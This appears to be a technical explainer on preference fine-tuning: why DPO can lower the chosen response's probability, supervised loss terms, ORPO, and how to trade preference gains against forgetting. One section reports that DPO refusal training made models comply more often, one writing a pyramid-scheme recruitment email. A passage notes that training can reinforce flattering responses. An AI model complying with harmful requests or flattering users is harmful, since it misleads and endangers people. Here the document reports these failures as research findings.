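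To find out how little it takes to cause the catastrophic kind, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After an epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one pair. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

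| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Included "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Included "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Included "No" and "Never" |

The first row is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other three rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made the opposite answer more likely. This can happen without long responses or conflicting examples, since the experiment had neither.

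A small example shows how DPO can make the chosen response less likely. A language model scores each word by multiplying the word's vector with a hidden state that represents the text so far. Suppose the chosen response is No, with vector (−1, 1), the rejected response is Never, with vector (−1.5, 0), and a third word, Yes, has vector (1, 1). DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors, which is (0.5, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden state raises the score of Yes by 1.5 and the score of No by 0.5, and lowers the score of Never by 0.75. If the starting probabilities were 0.10 for Yes, 0.85 for No and 0.05 for Never, they become 0.24, 0.75 and 0.01. The DPO loss still improves, because the log-ratio of No to Never grows by 1.25 nats.

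No and Never share a negative meaning, most of which cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder happens to point towards Yes. Training also changes the word vectors, which partly counteracts the effect. Razin and colleagues prove that, in the one-word case, the chosen word could not lose probability if training changed only the word vectors.

For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the model's hidden states. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$, and their analysis predicts more displacement when this score is high. They tested this by running DPO on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of differences between the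 two texts did not predict displacement.

### When safety training reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. When both responses were of the same kind, a reward model determined which was preferred. The models already refused most requests, so DPO compared two refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

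The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. Both models learned to comply more often, even though compliance was never preferred in the training data. For example, Llama produced two refusals before training when asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote the email after training.

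Adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates by more. Razin and colleagues also tried a separate set of responses from a range of models, which people had labelled. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses, in nats:

| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
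|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering produced more refusals than adding a supervised term, even though the chosen responses lost a lot of probability in the filtered runs. That probability must have gone to other refusals. A supervised term keeps the chosen responses from losing probability even when the drop would be harmless, while filtering removes the pairs that shift probability to the wrong responses. If a dataset contains many near-identical pairs, a developer should therefore try removing them before relying on a supervised term.

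### The combined loss

The usual form adds the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pairs}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a part that raises the chosen response and a part that lowers the rejected one. The two parts push equally hard on the log-probabilities, with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is the gap that training has opened between the responses. The supervised term adds a constant push of $\lambda$ on the chosen response and leaves the rejected response alone. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.03$, the two pushes on the chosen response are:

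| Gap (nats) | From DPO | From the supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 8.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |

The DPO term has the larger gradient at the start, but once the gap reaches 50 nats, the supervised term's gradient is about 45 times as large. For pairs the model already separates well, the rest of the run is almost ordinary SFT on the chosen responses.

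These pushes act on log-probabilities, whereas training changes the model's weights, which both responses share. Let $G$ be the squared length of the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, and let $O$ be its inner product with the corresponding gradient for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues' analysis implies that, with a single pair and very small steps of gradient descent, the chosen log-probability changes at the rate

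$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,(G-O)+\lambda G$$

With DPO alone, the chosen response loses probability whenever the overlap $O$ exceeds $G$. This can happen only if the rejected response has the larger gradient, which may be why the most harmful pairs in UltraFeedback often had a longer rejected response.

With the supervised term, the overlap must be much greater for the chosen response to lose probability. In the example above, it must exceed $1.6\,G$ at the start and about $46\,G$ at a gap of 50 nats. If the overlap is $1.3\,G$, a weight of 0.03 is enough to make the chosen response gain probability from the first step, but a weight of 0.01 is not.

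### Which responses the term imitates

Two papers from 2024 established the main versions of the term. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al.) computes it on the chosen responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al.) defines it for any "baseline" distribution of responses, such as the chosen responses, which the paper uses in its experiments, or the starting model's own answers.

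Both methods are abbreviated as RPO. In Pang and colleagues' Iterative RPO, it stands for reasoning preference optimization, and in Liu and colleagues' paper it stands for regularized preference optimization. Nvidia has also used it for a third method, reward-aware preference optimization, so a setting labelled "RPO" in a training log or software library could refer to any of the three.

The effect of the supervised term depends on which text it trains on. On the starting model's own samples, the term's average gradient begins at zero, as it does for self-generated text in PPO. Chosen responses differ from those samples because people or stronger models may have written them, and even the ones the model wrote itself were selected by preference. Training on them therefore pulls the model towards the preference data from the first update and can increase KL divergence from the reference model.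 If the chosen responses all begin by restating the question, the model will learn to do so too, whether or not that helped them win.

This pull is weaker if the SFT stage has already trained on the same responses, and it can be useful when the chosen responses are better than anything the model would write alone. But because of it, a supervised term on the chosen responses can't replace the KL penalty or a pretraining mix, which keep the model close to its existing behaviour.

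Some variants limit when the added term applies. Razin and colleagues mention DPOP, whose extra term acts only when the chosen response is less likely than it was before training. The term counters displacement, then stops acting once the response's probability returns to its starting level.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

The example above sums the supervised loss over the tokens of the response. Pang and colleagues divide that sum by the response's length, so the same $\lambda$ gives the supervised term less weight. For a 200-token response, a weight of 1 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.005 on the sum.

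It helps to compare the supervised push with DPO's push at the start of training, which is $\beta/2$. For a response of $T$ tokens, the ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\ \text{ if the loss is a sum},\qquad \rho=\frac{2\lambda}{\beta T}\ \text{ if it is an average}$$

The ratio is 0.6 in the worked example but only 0.1 for a 200-token response under Pang and colleagues' settings for grade-school mathematics, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. At a ratio of 0.1, the supervised term overtakes the DPO term at a gap of 29 nats instead of 8.5.

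Averaging also changes how much each response influences training. When the loss is a sum, every token counts equally, so a 1,000-token essay has 20 times the influence of a 50-token answer. Averaging over each response's tokens gives the two responses equal influence, so each token of the answer counts 20 times as much as a token of the essay. Neither method is always better, but averaging keeps a few very long responses from dominating the term. Some training code instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, which again gives long responses more influence.

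### The argument that the term is an adversarial regulariser

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the supervised term to reduce over-optimisation. They start from the problem that many reward functions can fit the same comparison data. These functions agree on the responses that the data cover but can differ widely elsewhere. Over-optimisation happens when the policy learns to produce a response that one fitted reward function overrates.

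They therefore choose the policy that does best against the least favourable plausible reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{data}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $y$ is a response from the policy, $y'$ is a response from the baseline distribution, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. An imagined adversary picks the reward $r$ to make the policy look as bad as possible relative to the baseline. Giving a low reward to a response that has won a thousand comparisons raises the data loss a great deal, but the adversary can give a low reward to a response that appears in no comparison without raising the loss at all. The policy therefore gains little by moving to responses that the comparisons don't cover. The coefficient $\eta$ sets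 the weight the adversary puts on hurting the policy relative to fitting the data.

Nobody could run this contest directly on a language model, but it reduces to a simple loss:

1. Under certain conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, so the policy can respond to a reward that is already fixed.
2. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the one from which DPO starts. The reward it earns, minus the KL penalty, is $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the factor that makes its probabilities sum to one.
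3. The remaining penalty is $\eta\,[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y')]$. Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves $-\eta\beta\log\big(\pi(y'\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big)$.
4. The reference model is fixed, so minimising this is the same as minimising $-\eta\beta\log\pi(y'\mid x)$, which is an SFT loss on the baseline responses.

The result is the DPO loss plus an SFT loss weighted by $\lambda=\eta\beta$. Liu and colleagues point out that $\beta$ alone changes only how strongly each pair affects DPO's gradient, whereas the SFT loss also changes the gradient's direction.

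They illustrate the difference with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain one comparison, in which A was preferred to B. DPO's loss is lowest whenever B has zero probability, however the rest is split between A and C. A model that answers C half the time therefore has the same loss as one that always answers A. With the SFT loss on A added, only the model that always answers A minimises the loss. The danger is that the model would become just as certain of A if the comparison had been mislabelled.

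### What the proof covers

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy a developer might hope to match, as long as the data cover that other policy. Liu and colleagues define the data as covering a policy if, for every candidate reward function, the error in scoring that policy's responses against the baseline's is at most a fixed multiple of the typical error on the pairs in the dataset. The data don't have to cover every bad response, which no dataset could.

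This multiple is at most the largest ratio between how often the policy and the baseline together produce a pair of responses and how often that pair occurs in the dataset. For example, if they produce a pair 20% of the time and it makes up 1% of the dataset, its ratio is 20. If they produce a pair that the dataset never contains, the bound is infinite, and any guarantee has to come from how the reward function generalizes from similar responses.

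Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability the shortfall in true reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. Four times as much data halves the bound. The bound also grows with the square of the coverage multiple and with $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R=5$, that last factor is about 22,000. The theorem shows what the shortfall depends on, but a developer can't use it to predict how well a particular model will do.

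The theorem sets both $\eta$ and $\beta$ in proportion to about $1/\sqrt N$, so their product, the weight of the SFT loss, shrinks roughly as $1/N$. This makes sense because more data narrow the range of reward models the adversary can choose from. The scaling suggests that the best weight for 7,000 pairs may be too large for 300,000.

Several of the proof's assumptions are doubtful for language models, including that the true reward is one of the candidates, that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that training finds the exact optimum. Exchanging the maximum and minimum also requires a condition that holds when any average of two candidate rewards is itself a candidate, and nothing guarantees this for the rewards a neural network can represent. The proof also covers only error from too few comparisons. If labellers consistently prefer flattery, the chosen responses will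 be flattering and the SFT loss will reinforce them.

Liu and colleagues added the loss to two versions of the Zephyr recipe, one trained on UltraFeedback and the other on a mix of about 7,000 pairs. They report that it greatly reduced the fall in the chosen responses' probability and gave better results than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. These results agree with the theory but don't confirm its explanation, because imitating good responses could improve a chat model even without over-optimisation.

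### Evidence from reasoning tasks

Pang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the supervised term. They trained Llama 2 70B Chat on questions with known answers. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. They then formed 55,000 to 60,000 training pairs, each with one solution that reached the right answer and one that didn't. They trained for up to 5,000 steps at a learning rate of $7\times10^{-7}$ and used 1,000 held-out problems to choose when to stop.

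They repeated this on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge and on competition problems from MATH. The table gives accuracy after one round of training:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
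| DPO with a supervised term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The combined loss did best on every task. On GSM8K it beat both SFT and DPO by a wide margin, so each part of the loss must have helped. On MATH it beat SFT alone by only 0.9 points, which suggests that most of its improvement over DPO came from imitating correct solutions. On ARC-Challenge it beat DPO by 2 points, which could be chance with 1,172 test questions.

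Running SFT before DPO didn't work as a replacement for mixing the two. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, and lowered it more when the model had first been trained on them with SFT. The combined loss raised the probability of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones. SFT alone raised both almost equally, probably because a wrong solution shares most of its wording with a right one. So DPO's penalty on the rejected solutions still mattered, even though the supervised term accounted for much of the effect.

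Pang and colleagues repeated the cycle, each time generating new solutions with the improved model and using it as the new reference. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the second, third and fourth rounds. They tested only the skills they were training, so the results don't show whether the supervised term preserved other skills.

They also note that their results may not apply everywhere. The model generated its own pairs, so both responses started out fairly likely, and they are unsure whether the supervised term is necessary when other models wrote the responses. They could also check responses against correct answers. A correct solution is worth imitating, but in ordinary chat data the chosen response may only be the better of two bad ones.

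### Evidence from chat models

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in a chat experiment in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on chat data and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with supervised weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They went no higher than 0.5 because the two losses were about equal at the start of training with that weight, and they wanted the supervised loss to have less influence than the DPO loss. A weight of 0.03 gave the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result.

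The length-controlled win rate below corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Agreement is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with a supervised term, $\lambda=0.03$ | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
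| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO. When the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, HyPO ignores the reference and trains the model until the chosen response has the higher probability.

The supervised term added 1.8 points to one measure and nothing to the other. That gain may be an overestimate, because Yuan and colleagues chose the best of five weights on the same benchmark they reported. They give scores only for the best weight, so readers can't tell how quickly results worsen at higher or lower weights.

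The weight of 0.03 appears to apply to a supervised loss averaged over tokens, although the formula sums it. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, so a supervised loss that matches it when halved must be about 1.4, which is plausible per token but far too low for a whole response. The DPO scores also match those of a run with $\beta=0.01$, which suggests that this run used the same value. If both inferences are right, the supervised term began with only about 3% of DPO's push on a 200-token response, so a small effect is unsurprising. Relative to DPO, the term is one-twentieth as strong as it is with a weight of 0.03 in the worked example.

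### Nemotron-4 and Llama 3

Nvidia used a supervised term with DPO when it trained Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. According to the model's technical report, long DPO runs overfitted, and a better score on one test, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a worse score on another, such as MMLU. Other models had written the preference responses, and Nvidia added an SFT loss on the chosen ones to keep the policy from moving far from them. It also used a reward model to find examples whose chosen responses were of high quality, which matters more when the policy is trained to imitate them.

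Nvidia searched for an SFT weight between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. Those values are much smaller than Pang and colleagues' weight of 1, but Nvidia's $\beta$ was also small, between $3\times10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-3}$.

For Llama 3 (2024), Meta added a supervised loss on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.2, using $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Meta credits the term with preserving the format of answers and stopping the chosen responses from losing probability. The learning rate was 20 times that of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, so the term may have been more necessary.

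Meta also left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a reply, out of the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both the preferred and the rejected response, so DPO tries to raise and lower their probability at the same time. Meta suspected that this conflict was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

Both reports show that large developers thought the term was worth including, but neither isolates its effect, so they are weaker evidence than Pang and colleagues' comparison.

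### ORPO, a one-stage version

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, merges SFT and preference fine-tuning into one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed it in 2024 after noticing that SFT on chosen responses also makes rejected ones more likely. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the average probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, or more exactly their geometric means. The first part is ordinary SFT, averaged over the length. The second part rewards higher odds for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the preference loss, so a larger value means less influence for the supervised loss, the reverse of its role above.

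With $p_w=0.5$, $p_l=0.4$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the supervised term pushes $\log p_w$ up with a gradient of magnitude 1, and the preference term adds 0.08. The preference term also pushes $\log p_l$ down with a gradient of magnitude 0.07. ORPO at this setting is therefore mostly SFT, with a weak penalty on the rejected responses.

ORPO needs no reference model, which saves memory and a training stage. But without a reference, nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. That matters little for a pretrained model that has yet to learn how to answer questions, but it matters more for a model that already has skills worth keeping.

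Results for contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) suggest that a supervised term can't fully replace the reference model. Like ORPO, CPO combines a preference loss that uses no reference model with a supervised loss on the chosen responses. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, its length-controlled win rate was below DPO's for all four starting models. The gap was 9.5 points for a Mistral 7B model that had been through SFT only on general chat data, and between 0.2 and 2.8 points for the others. On raw win rate, CPO beat DPO for two of the four models. The two methods differ in more than the reference model, so these results are only suggestive.

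### Choosing the weight

It helps to run DPO without the term first and read the model's new responses to the training prompts. If the chosen responses have lost probability but the new responses are just as good, the displacement is benign and the term may add little. If the new responses have changed meaning or broken their format, the developer should look for preference pairs whose two responses are nearly identical, as well as trying the term.

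The ratio $\rho$ gives a better starting point than a published value of $\lambda$. For a 200-token response, the settings above work out as follows:

| Setting | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Supervised loss | Starting ratio $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.03 | 0.1 | Sum | 0.6 |
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 1 | 0.1 | Average | 0.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.03 | Probably 0.01 | Probably an average | 0.03 |
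| Llama 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Probably an average | 0.02 |

Ratios from 0.02 to 0.1 are a reasonable starting range. At $\beta=0.1$ and 200 tokens, that means weights from 0.2 to 1 for an averaged loss, or from 0.001 to 0.005 for a summed loss. The weight needs adjusting whenever $\beta$ changes, because a smaller $\beta$ weakens DPO's push but not the supervised one.

A first sweep could use ratios of 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.2, with the learning rate, data and $\beta$ fixed. It is also useful to run SFT alone on the chosen responses. If that does as well as the combined loss, as it nearly did on MATH, the preference term is contributing little. Each ratio needs its own stopping point, because the supervised term keeps training the model on the chosen responses after the DPO gradient has become small.

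The log-probabilities of held-out pairs give the earliest signs that the weight is too large. In a healthy run with the supervised term, the log-probabilities of chosen responses hold steady or rise while those of rejected responses fall. If both rise at nearly the same rate, the run has turned into SFT. If the log-probabilities of chosen responses keep rising on the training pairs but start to fall on held-out pairs, the model is memorising the chosen responses in the training set.

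Other signs appear in the model's own answers, which take on the length and stock phrases of the chosen responses. Their win rate also drops towards that of SFT alone. If KL divergence from the reference model grows as $\lambda$ increases, the supervised term is pulling the model away from the reference, and a smaller weight or a supervised term on the reference model's own answers would be safer.

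## Balancing prior abilities against preference gains

A low learning rate, an early stop and a supervised loss term can each preserve older abilities, but each can also reduce what the model learns from the preference data. A developer who compares only the final model from each run can't tell whether a setting looks safe because it protects older abilities or because it hardly trained the model.

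### Comparing settings at equal gain

A fair comparison plots each saved checkpoint's preference gain against its loss of prior ability. The gain can be the win rate against the reference model's responses, as long as the judge was not used in training. The loss can be the average drop on older benchmarks or, better, the share of newly wrong answers.

Plotting a model's prior abilities against its preference gains at each checkpoint of a run gives a curve. A better training setting shifts this curve, so the model keeps more of its abilities at the same gain, while a setting that only makes the model learn less moves it back along the curve. Gao and colleagues found that varying the KL penalty only moved the model along a similar curve, of true reward against KL divergence.

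Chen and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO and REINFORCE on Llama 3.1 8B, and their results show why the distinction matters. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't score responses relative to one another. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
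|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

On general knowledge and arithmetic, GRPO gained more than SFT and lost less, so it was better however a developer weighs gains against losses. On instruction following, SFT gained 6.8 points more. An earlier SFT checkpoint with a gain of 18.4 points might have lost far less than 27.8. Without that checkpoint, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method.

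Comparing runs at equal KL divergence is cheaper, because it needs no judge. Lambert describes how the first researchers to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models did this, with a controller that adjusts the penalty after each update:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t),\qquad e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

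If the target KL divergence is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the penalty rises by 1%. This adjustment brings runs with different random seeds to about the same KL divergence. That works well for comparing seeds within one method, but two methods can reach the same KL divergence and improve by different amounts, so matching KL divergence can't replace a comparison at equal gain.

### An invented example

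Suppose a DPO run has produced four checkpoints. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the changes are in points.

| Checkpoint | Win rate against the reference model | Average change on older benchmarks | Change in translation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | −0.2 | −0.5 | 4 |
| B | 62% | −0.8 | −2.5 | 10 |
| C | 66% | −2.1 | −7.0 | 22 |
| D | 65% | −4.0 | −13.0 | 45 |

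If the developer will accept an average loss of at most 1 point, A and B qualify, and B has the higher win rate. If the model must instead win at least 65% of comparisons, C and D qualify, and C has the smaller average loss. The two rules therefore select different models from the same run. Neither rule selects D, because C has a higher win rate and smaller losses.

As training continues, scores on older benchmarks also fall more relative to the gain in win rate. They fall 0.1 points per extra point of win rate between A and B, and more than three times as much between B and C.

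The drop in translation is larger than the average drop. If the 1-point limit applied to each test separately, only A would pass. The right rule depends on how people will use the model. The developer should write the rule down before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick a limit that admits a favourite checkpoint. Neither rule uses KL divergence. A KL limit of 25 nats would rule out D but wouldn't help choose among the other three.

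No stopping point in the first run gives both a 65% win rate and an average loss under 1 point, so the developer tries two more runs. One uses a lower learning rate and ends at a 60% win rate with a loss of 0.6 points. Linear interpolation between A and B gives the first run the same loss at that win rate, so the slower run has only learned less and hasn't improved the tradeoff. The other run adds a supervised term and reaches a 66% win rate with a loss of 0.9 points, compared with 2.1 for C. This improves the tradeoff and meets both requirements.

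A real comparison would need more checkpoints, because the curve may bend between A and B. Each method should also get the same amount of tuning, since a method with ten settings has more chances to get a good result by luck than one with two.

### Averaging the weights before and after training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, drew such curves for many remedies, including some alternatives to the three main ones. They ran SFT on OpenLLaMA 3B with chat data, then used rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each, and the model trained on those. As reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

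They tried stopping after two, four, six or eight of the ten rounds, penalising distance from the starting weights, training with LoRA, and penalising changes in the model's predictions. All of these reduced forgetting, and all reduced the reward. The best trade-off almost everywhere came from averaging the weights of the models before and after preference training:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

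$\theta_0$ is the initial weights, $\theta$ is the final weights, and $\alpha$ sets their proportions in the average. Averaging needs no further training, so trying ten values of $\alpha$ requires only ten evaluations. Each value gives another point on the graph.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging against KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in PPO. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging preserved much more of the model's prior ability at the same reward. They used no penalty below 0.05 because PPO with a weaker penalty collapsed before reaching its best reward.

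They also mixed pretraining text into the rejection-sampling runs, using up to four times as much as the preference training data. This beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest mix, about 1.6 billion tokens, was only around 0.1% of the pretraining data, so it may have contained little text that exercised some abilities. The results were less encouraging than those of PPO-ptx in InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues did not test averaging.

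Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so their average can still use one set when the other fails. They prove a version of this for a simplified classifier, in which averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar and less when the models already use the same features. The early layers of a language model probably perform functions that all tasks need, such as representing word meanings. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, both reward and older abilities improved.

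They then divided the layers into three groups and gave each its own mixing weight. On Zephyr 7B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Chance could explain any one of these small gains, but all three scores improved.

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which they say reduces forgetting without lowering reward. In their formula, that value keeps a fifth of the change from preference training. It would be surprising if so little kept the full reward, so 0.2 may instead be the weight on the starting model. A developer should sweep the whole range of $\alpha$ instead of copying this value.

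Two years later, Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. They averaged each of three trained 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoint it had started from. Adding even a little of the starting model made Qwen2.5-Coder perform worse and OpenThinker3 perform severely worse. OpenThinker improved slightly overall but showed moderate forgetting.

These models had been through long training on code or reasoning examples, not a short preference stage. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their weights had moved further than is usual in merging studies, and that merging only two checkpoints may be too few. The first reason better explains the difference between the two results, because Lin and colleagues also merged only two. When two sets of weights are far apart, the point halfway between them may not be a working model. Averaging takes little compute, so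 it is worth trying first after a short run at a low learning rate, but it is unlikely to work after a long one. Lin and colleagues reported only average scores, so the merged model also needs testing item by item.

### Training on the model's own responses

Averaging repairs a model after training. Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* that training on the current model's own responses can prevent some of the damage. Chen and colleagues explain this effect with a simulation that compares methods at equal gain.

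The simulation represents prior knowledge as a bell curve on the left and the new task as another on the right. The model is also a single bell curve, and it starts on the left. Because it has only one peak, it can reach the new task only by moving away from the prior knowledge. By the time it covers 90% of the new task, it has lost 64% of its overlap with the prior knowledge if trained with a loss like that of SFT, and 70% if trained with a loss like that of reinforcement learning.

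The result reverses when the model has two peaks. The SFT loss trains the model on samples from the new task, and the model fits them partly by taking probability from the old peak, which loses 12% of its overlap. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples, which moves the second peak towards the new task and leaves the old one largely unchanged. A language model can already respond in many different ways, so it should behave more like the two-peak model. But when Chen and colleagues moved the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

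They also tested whether a lower learning rate could give SFT the same advantage. When the model trained on correct answers that it had written before training began, cutting the rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two. When the model instead generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT on them matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Generating fresh data once per epoch may therefore be enough, and it takes much less computation than doing so at every step.

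Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reads images and text, on a longer sequence of seven question-answering tasks. The forgetting column shows the average drop in accuracy on those tasks, from each task's peak to the end of training. MMMU and MMLU-Pro test general knowledge and reasoning, and POPE tests whether the model describes objects that aren't in an image.

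| Training | Average on the seven tasks | Forgetting | MMMU | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 | 86.6 |
| SFT, one task at a time | 54.0 | −10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 81.4 |
| SFT, all tasks together | 62.9 | – | 47.8 | 33.2 | 84.9 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | −2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 | 88.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.5 | – | 52.2 | 45.2 | 74.2 |
| ReMax | 53.9 | −3.8 | 48.7 | 35.4 | 85.2 |

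GRPO did better than sequential SFT on every measure, but the comparison isn't quite fair because SFT used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the reinforcement learning methods used $10^{-6}$. SFT also learned some tasks better, reaching 62.2% on questions about medical images against 41.3% for GRPO. But the overall average doesn't fit the explanation that GRPO forgot less because it learned less.

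Training on on-policy data may not be enough to preserve prior abilities. Like GRPO, ReMax is a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own responses, and it used the same learning rate and KL penalty, yet the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 12 points. The score fell only when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. With direct questions it rose by a point, so the model may have kept the knowledge but reasoned badly.

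In a smaller experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, Lai and colleagues added replay of earlier tasks to SFT. Replay reduced forgetting from 4.4 to 2.8 points but lowered average accuracy from 70.5% to 69.9%. With GRPO, forgetting was 0.4 points and average accuracy was 74.4%.

Lai and colleagues think GRPO forgets less than SFT because it makes selective updates. If all the sampled responses to a question earn the same reward, the reward produces no update. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer even if the model already knows it or is far from being able to produce it.

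Their own filtering experiment doesn't support this very well. They removed the questions that the starting model rarely or never answered correctly. If those questions produced few updates, removing them should have made little difference, but forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. They describe the explanation as empirically motivated, not proven, and Chen and colleagues' account has more direct evidence.

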